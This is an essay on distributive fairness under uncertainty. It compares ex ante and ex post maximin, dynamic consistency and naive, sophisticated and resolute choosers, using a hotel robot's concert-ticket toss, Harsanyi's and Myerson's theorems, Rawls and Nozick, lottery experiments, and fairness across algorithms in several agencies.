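In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that rules out preferring the toss to an outright gift. It assumes that each person and whoever chooses for them rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the chooser follows people's unanimous preferences. The chooser must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) describes this result as the basis of most applied work on welfare, and argues that it can overlook how benefits are distributed. Harsanyi thought his assumptions were modest, and Mongin (1994) quotes his claim that the theorem relies "merely" on respect for unanimity and the standard rules of rational choice under uncertainty.

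Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to one of those rules, called independence. It requires that if two results are equally good, swapping one for the other inside a lottery doesn't change how good the lottery is. For the concert ticket, the argument runs as follows:

1. A and B have equal claims, so giving the ticket to A, (1,0), is exactly as good as giving it to B, (0,1).
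2. The toss is a half chance of (1,0) and a half chance of (0,1).
3. By independence, the toss is just as good if (1,0) replaces (0,1).
4. After that replacement A gets the ticket whichever way the coin lands, so the toss is no better than giving A the ticket.

Diamond rejected the conclusion because the toss gives B a chance and the gift to A doesn't.

A utilitarian can accept the conclusion and explain away the intuition. Coin tosses are useful among people because they prevent favouritism and spare the loser some resentment. A robot with no favourites may not need them. But this doesn't fully answer B, who can still ask why he had no chance when his claim was as good as A's.

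Another reply keeps independence and changes what counts as a result. Losing a fair toss may be better than being passed over, so we could give the loser 0.1 for having had a chance. The total is then 1.1 with the toss and 1 without it, so a robot that maximises the expected total will toss the coin. But utilities now depend on what might have happened. If the designer can redescribe results whenever independence leads to an unwelcome conclusion, independence no longer rules anything out.

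The remaining option is to give up independence for choices that affect several people. Let p be the chance that A gets the ticket. Ex ante maximin scores a lottery at min(p, 1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. A rule that satisfies independence scores it at

p × W(1,0) + (1 − p) × W(0,1),

where W measures how good a result is overall. This is a straight line in p, so it can never be highest in the middle only. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, use this contrast to explain why anyone who strictly prefers to share out chances must break with expected utility. They also explain the trouble that follows if such a person gets to choose again.

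### Tossing again

Suppose the robot tosses the coin and A wins. Before handing over the ticket, the robot works out the best plan from this moment on:

| Option | A expects | B expects | Lowest expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A the ticket | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss again | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

The robot tosses again. If B wins this time, the comparison is the same with the names reversed, so the robot tosses a third time. It keeps tossing until the concert is over and neither guest has received the ticket. Each time, it planned to toss once more and then hand over the ticket, but it never carried out the second step. Its choices lack dynamic consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when its later steps arrive.

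A record of past totals doesn't help here, although it was enough for the robot that abandoned its plan because it had forgotten yesterday's drink. The record correctly shows 0 for both guests, but it doesn't show that B has already had his chance.

The same thing can happen without a coin or endless repetition. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, imagines a society of two people with a 5 percent risk of disaster. After it adopts one of two policies for preparing for the disaster, it can leave people's incomes alone or make a transfer that equalises them. The final utilities for A and B are:

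| | No transfer | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster (95%) | 500 and 1,000 | 500 and 500 |
| Disaster (5%) | 1,000 and 400 | 500 and 500 |

A could be a builder who has more work after a flood. If the society never makes the transfer, A's expected utility is 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 525 and B's is 970. None of the eight possible plans has a minimum expected utility above 525, so ex ante maximin picks this one. If the disaster then happens, B has 400. A transfer would raise the minimum to 500, so a planner who looks only at the present makes it. But if the society will make that transfer after a disaster, A's expected utility is only 500 from the beginning. A, who has the worse prospects, therefore loses 25 in expected utility because the society doesn't keep to a plan that it adopted for his sake.

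### Machina's mother

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answered this problem with a story, which Andreoni and colleagues retell. A mother has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abby wins the toss, but Ben points out that, by his mother's own preferences, she should toss again. She refuses, telling him, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

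Her reply makes sense if risks that people have already borne still count. Ben had a real one-in-two chance before the coin landed, and that chance was part of what she gave him, even though he lost. Suppose she agreed to toss again if Abby won the first toss. Abby would then have to win twice, so her chance of getting the treat would be 1/4 and Ben's would be 3/4. Although the extra toss looks fair by itself, a plan that includes it favours Ben.

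A robot can reach the mother's answer by judging every option from the start of the plan, including the branch that didn't happen. If it gives A the ticket, the whole plan has expected shares of 0.5 each for A and B. If it tosses again only because A won, the expected shares are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The first plan is better under ex ante maximin, so the robot gives A the ticket.

Machina also questioned the argument that the mother's preferences are irrational because they lead her to abandon her plans. They lead her to do this only if she ignores everything that might have happened but didn't. Economists call this assumption consequentialism, a narrower idea than the moral theory of the same name. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's point that the assumption is a version, for choices over time, of separability, the principle his opponents were trying to defend.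 Separability requires that the value of one branch doesn't depend on the others. The mother denies this when she says that Ben's lost chance matters, so a critic can't just assume it. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) similarly argues that if someone values a prospect in its own right, this kind of argument can't show that her choices over time are irrational.

That shows the mother isn't inconsistent, but not how far back she should look. A robot that counts past risks also needs a starting date, and ex ante maximin doesn't specify one. Suppose A and B had equal chances of winning a bottle of wine worth 1 in a raffle this morning, and A won. If the robot's plan starts before the raffle, the robot can toss a coin for the concert ticket, because each guest's expected total is then 1. If the plan starts after the raffle, A is already ahead and the ticket should go to B.

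### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers respond differently when they can see that their preferences will change. Economists write about naive and sophisticated choice in research on changing tastes, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* treats Robert Strotz's 1956 paper as the classic in that field. Andreoni and colleagues trace the term "resolute" to Edward McClennen's 1989 work.

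To see the drawbacks of each, suppose the concert has already begun. The robot has time for five tosses, and each toss after the first reduces the ticket's value by a tenth. The robot uses ex ante maximin and, when it stops tossing, gives the ticket to whoever won the last toss.

At each step, a naive robot picks the plan that is best from then on, without foreseeing that it will drop that plan. It tosses five times. By then the ticket is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so each guest's expected share has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33. Such a robot is easy to build by accident because it doesn't need to remember the tosses or commit itself to anything.

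A sophisticated robot predicts its own later choices by working backwards. After the fifth toss it will have to hand over the ticket. After the fourth it will prefer a fifth, after the third it will prefer a fourth, and so on. It therefore knows from the start that it will toss five times, but knowing this doesn't stop it. To stop after one toss, it needs to bind itself, such as by leaving the ticket with the receptionist and telling her to give it to the winner of the first toss. It would accept this arrangement if it cost less than about a third of the ticket's value.

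With no limit on the number of tosses, the sophisticated robot can't find a plan it will follow, because whatever it predicts about its own choices turns out to be wrong. If it expects to hand over the ticket after some later toss, it prefers to wait for that toss. If it expects never to hand over the ticket, it prefers to hand it over now, since one guest at the concert is better than none.

A resolute robot chooses a plan at the start and carries it out. It tosses a coin once and gives the winner the ticket. It needs to remember that the toss took place and who won, but it doesn't need a receptionist. It must also use that memory to judge its options from the standpoint of the start of the plan. A naive robot with a perfect record of every toss would still toss again, because it judges its options only by what can still happen.

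| Robot | Tosses | Each guest's expected share | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 0.33 | Nothing |
| Sophisticated, unable to commit | 5 | 0.33 | A forecast of its own choices |
| Sophisticated, able to commit | 1 | 0.5, less the cost of committing | The forecast and something that binds it |
| Resolute | 1 | 0.5 | A record of the toss and the plan |

A resolute robot can still respond to news. If A falls ill after winning, a good plan already provides for B to go instead. The robot may even have a reason to toss again, for example if it discovers that the coin lands in A's favour 90 percent of the time. Letting A's win stand would complete a plan with expected shares of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Responding to A's win with a toss of a fair coin would make the shares 0.45 and 0.55. In this case B can fairly complain that he never had the chance he was promised, a complaint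 Ben couldn't make.

### The price of judging by results

Under ex post maximin, the robot has no reason to toss again once A has won, so it doesn't need a commitment to its original plan to stop it. Someone will end up with nothing whether it hands A the ticket or tosses again. If the toss itself makes anyone worse off, even slightly, leximin favours handing the ticket over at once.

The rule is dynamically consistent because its score is an average over the branches that chance may take. If b stands for a branch and P(b) for its probability,

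E[minᵢ Uᵢ] = Σ_b P(b) × E[minᵢ Uᵢ | b].

Each branch adds its own amount, so the best choice within a branch is the same whether the robot makes it in advance or once that branch has occurred, as long as the robot remembers people's totals. The ex ante score, minᵢ Σ_b P(b) × E[Uᵢ | b], doesn't split up by branch, because the person with the worst prospects overall may not be the one worst off in the branch that occurs.

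In the disaster example, an ex post planner intends from the start to make the transfer if disaster strikes, and then makes it. According to Prettenthaler, the economist Peter Hammond concluded that the ex post standard is the ethically relevant one. The standard is also compatible with dynamic consistency.

But the guests may prefer the toss. Suppose the robot can exchange the concert ticket for two drinks, each worth 0.4 to the guest who gets it. Under ex post maximin, the robot chooses the drinks, because they give each guest 0.4, while the toss always leaves someone with 0. Yet each guest's expected utility from the toss is 0.5, so both would choose it if they maximize expected utility. The rule would require the same exchange even if the drinks were worth only 0.01 each.

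Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish two forms of the Pareto principle, which requires society to respect unanimous preferences. The ex ante form applies to preferences before uncertainty is resolved, and the ex post form to preferences afterwards. Exchanging the ticket for drinks breaks only the ex ante form, because after a toss the loser would rather have had the drink.

How much this matters depends on why people agree. If two guests both want a coin toss and know that each has an even chance of winning, they have a strong claim to get it. Their agreement would mean less if each wrongly thought he had an 80 percent chance, because those beliefs can't both be true. Mongin and Pivato also point out that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't extend well to the setting most economists consider standard, where probabilities come from people's own beliefs.

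Combining the two standards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot gives weight λ to the ex ante score and 1 − λ to the ex post score. The toss then scores 0.5λ and the drinks score 0.4, so the robot respects the guests' wishes only if λ is above 0.8. But once A has won, another toss also scores 0.5λ and handing over the ticket scores 0, so a robot that gives any weight to ex ante fairness will toss again unless it is resolute.

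### Myerson on the timing of choices

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules give the same result before and after chance has settled matters. He represented each choice by the set S of utility allocations that are available, and a rule by a function f that picks an allocation from every such set. His first theorem, as Prettenthaler sets it out, has these premises:

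1. Only utilities matter. The rule takes account of the available allocations, but not of what the options are or how they came about.
2. The sets are convex and comprehensive. If two allocations are available, so is any weighted average of them, which a lottery can provide. If an allocation is available, so is any allocation that gives people less.
3. The rule is Pareto optimal. It never picks an allocation when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.
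4. The rule is linear: f(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T).

According to the theorem, such a rule must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights are fixed, but they need not be equal.

Suppose the robot will face the options in S with probability λ and those in T otherwise. Linearity requires that what people can expect is the same whether the robot makes a plan for both cases in advance (the left side of the equation) or waits to see which set it faces (the right side).

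Maximin fails this test. Suppose the robot has six hours to help A and B tomorrow, and the day is equally likely to be dry or wet. If it's dry, an hour of help is worth 1 to A or 0.5 to B. If it's wet, an hour is worth 0.5 to A or 1 to B.

| Rule | Dry day (A, B) | Wet day (A, B) | Expected (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, decided tomorrow | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Maximin, planned today | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |
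| Maxsum, at either time | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |

This is the drinks example with two kinds of weather instead of two evenings. Both guests gain if the robot applies maximin to the whole plan.

Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires only that nobody expects less when the robot plans ahead. If the rule also respects unanimity, and removing options it wouldn't have picked never changes its choice, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Maximin counts as egalitarian. The Nash rule is neither, so planning ahead with it must sometimes make someone's prospects worse.

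Prettenthaler quotes Myerson's comment that, under a concave rule, timing "would never be a cause for dispute" because everyone would agree to plan ahead. Both guests in the example would agree today. But if tomorrow is dry, B will get nothing instead of 2, and he may well dispute it. In Myerson's own example, two people prefer a toss between (10,0) and (0,10) to a certain (4,4). Prettenthaler similarly doubts that a true egalitarian would call the result of the toss equitable. He accepts that, as a result, a society that always puts the worst-off victims first can't let people take whatever risks they like.

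Defenders of fairness have their strongest case against linearity, which assumes, as Diamond denied, that sharing out chances is equivalent to sharing out results. Prettenthaler proves that linearity plays the same part in Myerson's theorem as independence does in a version of Harsanyi's theorem that Mongin proved, so anyone convinced by Diamond has reason to reject both assumptions. Defenders can instead drop the premise that only utilities matter, and count the toss itself as something the robot owes B. Rejecting unanimity is harder to defend, because the robot would then sometimes choose what everyone it serves expects to be worse.

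A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, warns that an AI acting for all of humanity must add up people's utilities, because any alternative can lead it to choose something bad for everyone. The warning is fair for the naive robot, which leaves both guests with nothing, and for the ex post robot, which swaps the ticket for two poor drinks. It doesn't apply to a resolute robot that uses ex ante maximin and breaks ties by leximin, because that robot never picks a plan when another would give everyone a higher expected share. The post's argument assumes that the AI ranks prospects by expected utility, which the resolute robot doesn't do.

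A designer who prefers the ex post standard can keep a weaker kind of unanimity. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) proposes that a prospect counts as better for someone only if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely as the alternative to bring him up to that level, and more likely for some level. By this standard, the toss isn't better for A than a drink worth 0.4, because the drink is certain to give him 0.4 and the toss gives him at least that much only half the time. The robot can therefore choose the drinks without overruling anyone. But it could also choose drinks worth 0.01, so the weaker principle does little to limit how much expected utility the robot may give up for fairness. As the paper's title indicates, combining this principle with a similar one for society as a whole leads back to maximising the expected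 total.

### What people do once chance has played out

People also change their minds about fair chances. Andreoni and colleagues studied this with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego, who divided lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. A computer had already assigned ten of the 20 tickets, and the participant assigned the other ten. The family with the winning ticket received $10 through the charity GiveDirectly. Participants saw photographs of the families but didn't know which was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

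Suppose the computer has given eight tickets to family A and two to family B. A participant who wants equal chances gives two of his own tickets to A and eight to B, so each family holds ten. He then learns that one of his tickets has won, but not which one. The computer's tickets no longer matter, and his division now gives A a 20 percent chance and B 80 percent. He can keep this division or change it to five tickets each.

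A group of 71 participants who hadn't expected a chance to revise changed 68 percent of their divisions, and 71 percent of those changes were to an even split. In 44 percent of cases across all four main groups, participants equalised the overall chances first and then split the remaining tickets evenly, which was by far the most common pattern. In 17 percent, they equalised the overall chances and kept to their decision, as Machina's mother did. Experience with both kinds of choice didn't make reversals less common.

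Participants cared about these choices. Andreoni and colleagues offered some participants a larger prize if they gave all ten of their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants refused 75 percent of the time when the prize rose by 10 cents, and 47 percent of the time when it rose by $5.

The reversal makes the overall chances, as calculated at the start, unequal. If the participant always switches to an even split when one of his tickets wins, family A's overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65 percent. A sophisticated chooser who cared about the overall chances would want to prevent this, so Andreoni and colleagues let 72 people give up the option to revise. They chose to give it up 41 percent of the time and to keep it 30 percent, and otherwise said they didn't care.

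This apparent demand for commitment came mostly from participants who had shown no need for it. Those who had never revised in earlier rounds gave up the option to revise more than 65 percent of the time, perhaps to avoid answering twice. Those who had always switched from equal overall chances to an even split gave it up only 17 percent of the time and kept it more than half the time, which suggests they wanted to switch.

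In another test, 46 people wrote instructions in advance for the case where one of their tickets won. Someone who cares about overall chances should repeat their first division, since the instructions are part of the same plan. Only 16 percent of the instructions kept the overall chances equal, while 57 percent specified an even split. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common approach is to apply a simple rule of equal treatment to whichever tickets are still in play. When asked to explain their revisions, some participants wrote "Same as before".

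This is much like the stepwise rule, applied to chances instead of drinks. It also resembles the narrow equity that Exley and Kessler found, in which people equalised one kind of token and ignored the other. Unlike naive planners, many of the participants foresaw what they would do later and planned for it, but they didn't treat the two decisions as parts of one plan.

The evidence is less direct for the concert ticket. No family had won when participants revised their choices, so nobody had to take a prize away from a known winner. There was also only one revision, and the participants had no stake in the result. They might have sided with Machina's mother if family A had already been celebrating a win.

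Andreoni and colleagues see the same pattern in public policy. Before a disaster, it may seem fair that everyone can buy insurance at a reasonable price. Afterwards, voters want to help the victims who didn't buy it, and expecting that help gives people less reason to insure themselves. A robot that asked its guests at every step what was fair could undermine its own plans in the same way.

### Choosing what to give up

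A designer would like the robot to give people fair chances, to work out the best plan afresh at any moment, and never to overrule what everyone prefers. None of the rules manages all of this:

| Rule | Prefers the toss to giving A the ticket | Can re-plan from scratch | Follows unanimous preferences over prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxsum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante maximin, resolute | Yes | No | Yes |
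| Ex post maximin | No | Yes, if it remembers totals | No |

If the robot gives up ex ante fairness, it is simple and consistent, but with maxsum it has no reason to let B into the draw. If it gives up unanimity over prospects, it protects whoever would lose the gamble, even when both guests want to take it. If it gives up re-planning from scratch, it must record past risks and follow plans that no longer look fair.

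For a concert ticket, the last of these seems to have the smallest drawbacks. There is only one toss to record, losing does B no lasting harm, and he can understand that he had his chance. The ex post rule is more attractive when the loser would suffer badly, as with pain relief or a flood, because a fair chance of relief is little comfort to someone in agony.

The conflict also shrinks when there is more to share. If the hotel has seven equally good tickets over a season, the robot can give each of the two guests three and toss a coin for the seventh, which leaves it only one toss to stand by. Each guest gets 3.5 tickets on average and is certain of at least 3, and no plan does better by either standard.

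## Whether the rule belongs to single decisions at all

So far the robot has applied maximin to a drink, a stay and a concert ticket, but Rawls wrote in 1974 that he meant it for institutions, not small-scale decisions. His difference principle, as quoted in Freeman's *A Response* (2024), requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". He applied it to the basic structure of society, meaning the major institutions and how they divide rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. The Prindle Institute (2026) lists these institutions as a constitution, an independent judiciary, property law, an economic structure and a family structure.

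Even for institutions, the principle applies only after a society has secured equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and enough savings for the future, as *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* explains. It is then used to compare what people can expect over a complete life. This makes it closer to the look-ahead rule, with a lifetime as the horizon, than to a rule for a single decision such as tonight's drink.

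A designer therefore can't defend the stepwise rule by citing Rawls. But Rawls may have been wrong to limit the principle in this way.

### Nozick on small cases

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, objected that Rawls was protecting his principle from the cases that test it best. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can judge small situations more reliably than whole societies, because it is hard to keep track of everything that matters in a whole society.
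2. A correct principle of justice applies to situations of every size.
3. The difference principle gives unacceptable answers in some small situations.
4. So it isn't a correct principle of justice for societies either.

Nozick gives the example of eyesight. If we must do the most for whoever is worst off, it seems that we should take an eye from someone who can see and give it to someone who is blind. A Rawlsian can reply that basic liberties come first and presumably protect people's bodies, so the difference principle doesn't apply to eyes. This reply answers Nozick's example, but not small cases in which no liberty is at stake.

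The second premise matters most. Nozick asks why principles should apply only to the basic structure. Gibson (2021), writing about healthcare, answers that the difference principle is about reciprocity. People in a society produce things together that none of them could produce alone, so everyone has a claim to a share. Those with more talent or luck can fairly ask the others to cooperate only on terms the others have reason to accept. On this reading, the principle sets terms for people who depend on each other's work and is not a general formula for dividing things up. The two hotel guests didn't make the drinks together, so this reason for maximin doesn't apply to them.

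Gibson was replying to the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who applies maximin and leximin to individual patients. Tännsjö accepts that Rawls wouldn't have done this, but argues that the idea behind Rawls's theory, that one person's gain can't make up for another's loss, is just as true of two patients as of two social classes. Gibson agrees that Rawls held this idea but doesn't think it leads to the difference principle without reciprocity.

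The arithmetic of repeated choices suggests another answer to Nozick. A society's institutions together determine nearly everything a person gets, but a single decision determines only part of it, and the person who does worst in one part may do best in another. Nozick partly accepts this. He allows that a part can be unjust by itself if it is meant to counterbalance an injustice elsewhere, but he treats such cases as exceptions. Over a series of drinks they are normal, because a cup that favours A makes up for one that favours B.

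Neither answer shows that maximin is wrong for a hotel robot, but the robot's designer needs a different reason for using it, such as evidence that the guests want it.

### Choosing the principle behind the veil

Limiting the principle to institutions doesn't avoid the problem of repeated choices, because societies revise their institutions. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that people behind Rawls's veil would reject the principle partly for this reason. He tests three versions of the principle on a society of two people, Alice and Bob.

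The strictest version looks at the lowest level of well-being that anyone could end up with, however unlikely. Suppose one basic structure gives Alice and Bob 101 each with a probability of 99 percent and 1 each otherwise, while another gives Alice 2 and Bob 3 for certain. The strict version favours the second, although the first makes them equal whatever happens and gives each an expected 100. This version combines fairness between people with Wald's caution about chance, and the problem comes entirely from the caution. Gustafsson cites similar examples from Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). These examples count against Wald's rule but not against maximin across people.

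An ex post version of the rule has the same fault we saw when the robot exchanged the concert ticket for drinks. The robot would give each person 2 rather than take an even chance of (5,1) or (1,5), although the gamble would give each of them 3 on average.

Rawls himself favoured an ex ante version. Gustafsson's case against it starts with a choice between structures A and B. If the society chooses B, Alice and Bob get 4 each. If it chooses A, an event with even chances decides which of them will do well, and the society can then keep A or switch to B:

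| | Keep A | Switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance favours Alice | 9 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Chance favours Bob | 1 and 9 | 3 and 3 |

Keeping constitution A whatever happens gives each person an expected 5, so the principle favours A at first. Once chance has favoured someone, the principle favours B, because switching gives everyone 3 while keeping A leaves someone with 1. A society that applies the principle afresh each time ends with 3 for everyone, less than the 4 it would have got by choosing B at the start. A society that predicts the switch chooses B straight away and gets 4. Only a society that sticks to A gets the expected 5. These three societies correspond to the naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers in the concert ticket example.

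Both Alice and Bob can expect more from a principle that sticks to A. Gustafsson therefore concludes that people behind the veil would reject a principle that doesn't, even though Rawls doesn't let them guess their odds of being Alice or Bob.

A resolute version of the principle would stick to A, but it would need a starting time, as the robot did after the raffle. Gustafsson argues that no time is suitable. Societies rarely have an exact founding date, and people born later have no reason to care what they could have expected before they existed. Giving each generation its own starting time doesn't work either, because generations overlap and could then have conflicting instructions. Rawls also required that people reach the same principles whenever they step behind the veil, which rules out using the date to pick a starting time.

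Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson's cases beg the question in favour of utilitarianism, because they rely on the assumption that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. We can illustrate the worry with one person gambling between 9 and 1. He may reasonably risk the 1 for a chance of the 9, since either result would be his. But if Alice gets the 9 and Bob the 1, Bob doesn't benefit from Alice's luck.

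This reply is more convincing after Alice has been lucky than before. At the start, Alice and Bob have the same prospects and would both choose to stick to A. Gustafsson needs only the principle that a society shouldn't follow a plan when another would give everyone a higher expectation. A resolute form of maximin satisfies this principle without being utilitarian. He does have to assume that the people behind the veil aren't extremely afraid of risk.

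Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that counterintuitive results in a few contrived examples don't show that people would reject the difference principle. That would be a good answer if people had to choose between the difference principle and a quite different one with worse faults. But Gustafsson points out that they could also compare it with a principle that gives the same answers everywhere except in the troublesome case.

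The missing starting time is less of a problem for a robot than for a society. A hotel stay begins at check-in, so the hotel robot can measure everyone's expectations from then. A robot that serves a family for 20 years has a harder task, because children may be born after it has made its plans.

### When every algorithm is fair

Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raises a problem for researchers who want to build Rawls's difference principle into separate algorithms. Each algorithm may satisfy the principle in its own decisions while the society that uses them all does not. The missing property would guarantee that applying the principle one decision at a time always makes the worst-off people as well off as possible.

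An example in support of this argument has two students, Dana and Eli, who receive stipends in two separate rounds. In each round a committee chooses between equal and unequal awards:

| | Equal awards (Dana, Eli) | Unequal awards (Dana, Eli) |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 2 | 2, 5 |
| Second round | 2, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Total | 4, 4 | 8, 7 |

In the first round, Eli's extra 3 doesn't benefit Dana, who has the lower stipend. In the second, Dana's extra 4 doesn't benefit Eli. The committee is therefore supposed to reject both inequalities, which leaves each student with 4 when Dana could have had 8 and Eli 7.

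But maximin permits the unequal awards, because the lowest stipend in each round is 2 whichever awards the committee chooses. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the higher stipends. It favours the unequal awards both times, so the students still end up with 8 and 7.

The example works only against a stricter principle that forbids an inequality unless the worst-off person gains from it. Gibson takes this reading from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who found two versions of the difference principle in Rawls. A change from (5,8) to (5,10) breaks the strict version, because the worse-off person gains nothing. The more permissive version allows it, because no available option would give that person more than 5. Rawls accepted leximin in 1971 and later wrote that the difference between leximin and maximin doesn't matter in practice. Gibson thinks the principle doesn't have to settle cases like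 this.

The example works if the equal award is 3 each instead of 2. Both maximin and leximin then favour the equal award in each round, and the students finish with 6 each, whereas the unequal awards would have given them 8 and 7. The hotel cup example also counts against both rules, so Franke's conclusion holds even though the original stipends don't support it.

How much this matters depends on whether the same people lose out each time. Suppose 20 agencies can each either give everyone 2, or give half the population 5 and the other half 1. Under maximin, every agency chooses the first option, and everyone ends up with 40. If all the agencies choose the unequal option, and each picks its winners at random, people average 60 and fewer than 1 percent end up with less than 40. But if the same half loses every time, those people end up with 20.

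Losses often fall on the same people. A poor credit record can hurt someone's chances of getting a job or cheap insurance as well as a loan. When losses overlap like this, fair choices by each agency protect people who would otherwise lose everywhere. If losses fell at random, the same choices would mostly cost everyone money.

Even in the random case, about ten people in a country of ten million would lose out at all 20 agencies and end up with 20. Strict maximin puts those ten people first, so it still favours giving everyone 40. According to *Who are the least advantaged* (2006), philosophers usually interpret Rawls's principle as leximin, but he meant it to give priority to the total or average benefits of a larger group. If that group is the poorest tenth of the population, its members average about 45 with the random inequalities, so Rawls's version favours those inequalities over equal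 shares.

Like maxsum, a rule that identifies the least advantaged group once and maximises its total can be applied to each decision separately and still achieve its goal overall. If every agency favours the same poor district, the district's total is as high as possible, provided that one agency's choice doesn't change another's options. But the rule keeps favouring the same group even when someone else has become worse off. A hotel that always favoured A would serve him his favourite drink every evening and leave B with 2 each time.

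### Other ideas of fairness

Changing to another theory of fairness won't remove the problem. In *Fairness and Aggregation*, Paseau and Saunders (2015) show that two fair distributions can add up to an unfair one, and that two unfair ones can add up to a fair one. This holds for two leading theories: that people should get shares in proportion to their claims, and that a distribution should leave people as little short of their claims as possible.

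An invented case shows how proportional shares can go wrong. Two partners agree that pay should follow hours worked. On a small job that earns 4, the first partner works one hour and the second works three. On a large job that earns 40, the first works three hours and the second works one. If they divide each payment by the hours spent on that job, the first partner receives 1 + 30 = 31 and the second receives 3 + 10 = 13, although both have worked four hours. They could defend this difference if the large job was harder, but not if it paid more only by luck.

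Unequal splits can cancel out over time. If two people with equal claims share four tickets today and four tomorrow, a 3–1 split followed by a 1–3 split gives them four each. Equal splits would have given the same totals, so we can't tell whether the totals are fair by checking whether each split was.

Paseau and Saunders also offer a formal proof that no theory of fairness, apart from trivial ones, can guarantee that fair distributions stay fair when added together. They don't treat this as an objection to any particular theory, but it weakens Nozick's second premise, because a principle can give the right answer for a whole series and the wrong one for each part.

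### Several robots without a common record

A robot that serves the same people every evening can plan the whole series of decisions itself, but often different systems make the decisions. *Algorithm Diversity*, by Nallur, O'Toole and colleagues, notes that in energy and transport, it can be hard to ensure that each participant gets a fair reward when the parts of a system act independently.

Suppose one city agency uses an algorithm to award travel grants, and another uses one to award sports grants. Both serve A and B, and we can treat each £100 as one unit of utility. The travel agency can award (4,4) or (10,1), and the sports agency can award (4,4) or (2,9).

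| Arrangement | A | B | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency applies maximin alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The agencies share a record of past grants | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One planner chooses both grants | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Each agency awards the largest total, then a tax moves 1 from A to B | 11 | 11 | **11** |

A shared record gives the agencies a running total. This makes no difference here because the first agency awards equal grants, but it helps when an earlier decision was unequal. If the travel agency's only option had been (6,3), a sports agency without the record would award (4,4), for totals of 10 and 7. With the record, it would award (2,9), for totals of 8 and 12, which raises the lower total from 7 to 8.

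The record can also cause mistakes if several agencies act on it at once. Suppose it shows 10 for A and 5 for B, and two agencies can each award (4,4) or (2,9). Each sees that B is behind and awards (2,9), so the totals become 14 and 23. If the second agency had waited to see the first one's award, it would have awarded (4,4), and the totals would have been 16 and 18. To avoid this, each agency has to update the record before the next one decides.

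The agencies also need a common scale, as the two guests did. The record reduces people's privacy, because it shows what each person has received in every part of life that the systems cover.

One planner in charge of both agencies raises the floor to 10. To do so, it must know both agencies' options before either commits, and it must have the authority to overrule them. A hotel manager could give one program control of the drinks and the music. Rival companies would probably refuse such an arrangement, and a city may have good reason not to let one office decide everything its residents receive.

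Even a very powerful planner wouldn't control the whole basic structure. If a government let one program set everyone's taxes and benefits, that program would be close to the kind of institution Rawls had in mind, but people's prospects would still depend on housing, jobs and the systems landlords and employers use. Applying maximin to the program alone would therefore only move Franke's problem to a higher level.

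*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the published response to Franke, suggests that a universal basic income or a tax on billionaires may reduce inequality more than fairness rules in algorithms. One advantage is that a tax office can correct the combined effect of many decisions without knowing who made them. It needs to know that A's income is higher than B's, but not how A's grant applications went.

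In the grants example, the tax leaves the worst-off person with the most only because the agencies stop applying maximin. If both agencies use maxsum, which picks the largest total, they give A and B 22 units between them, and the tax can divide these equally. If they apply maximin, they give out only 16, and a tax can't recover the other six. So a designer who expects taxes to correct inequality has a reason to use maxsum in each agency, while one who doesn't has a reason to protect the worst-off person directly.

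This division of labour is riskier when every decision favours the same person. Suppose the sports agency's unequal option is (9,2) instead of (2,9). Choosing the largest totals then leaves A with 19 and B with 3, unless a tax later moves some of A's share to B. Moving 8 units would give each 11, but collecting taxes costs money and may discourage work. B will end up with more than the 8 he would have had under maximin only if at least about 45 percent of what A pays reaches him.

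Some losses are also hard to make up with money. A basic income helps someone who didn't get a grant, but it is poor compensation for a patient who didn't get pain relief. Nozick would object to the tax in any case, because he thought such redistribution gives some people partial ownership of other people's work.

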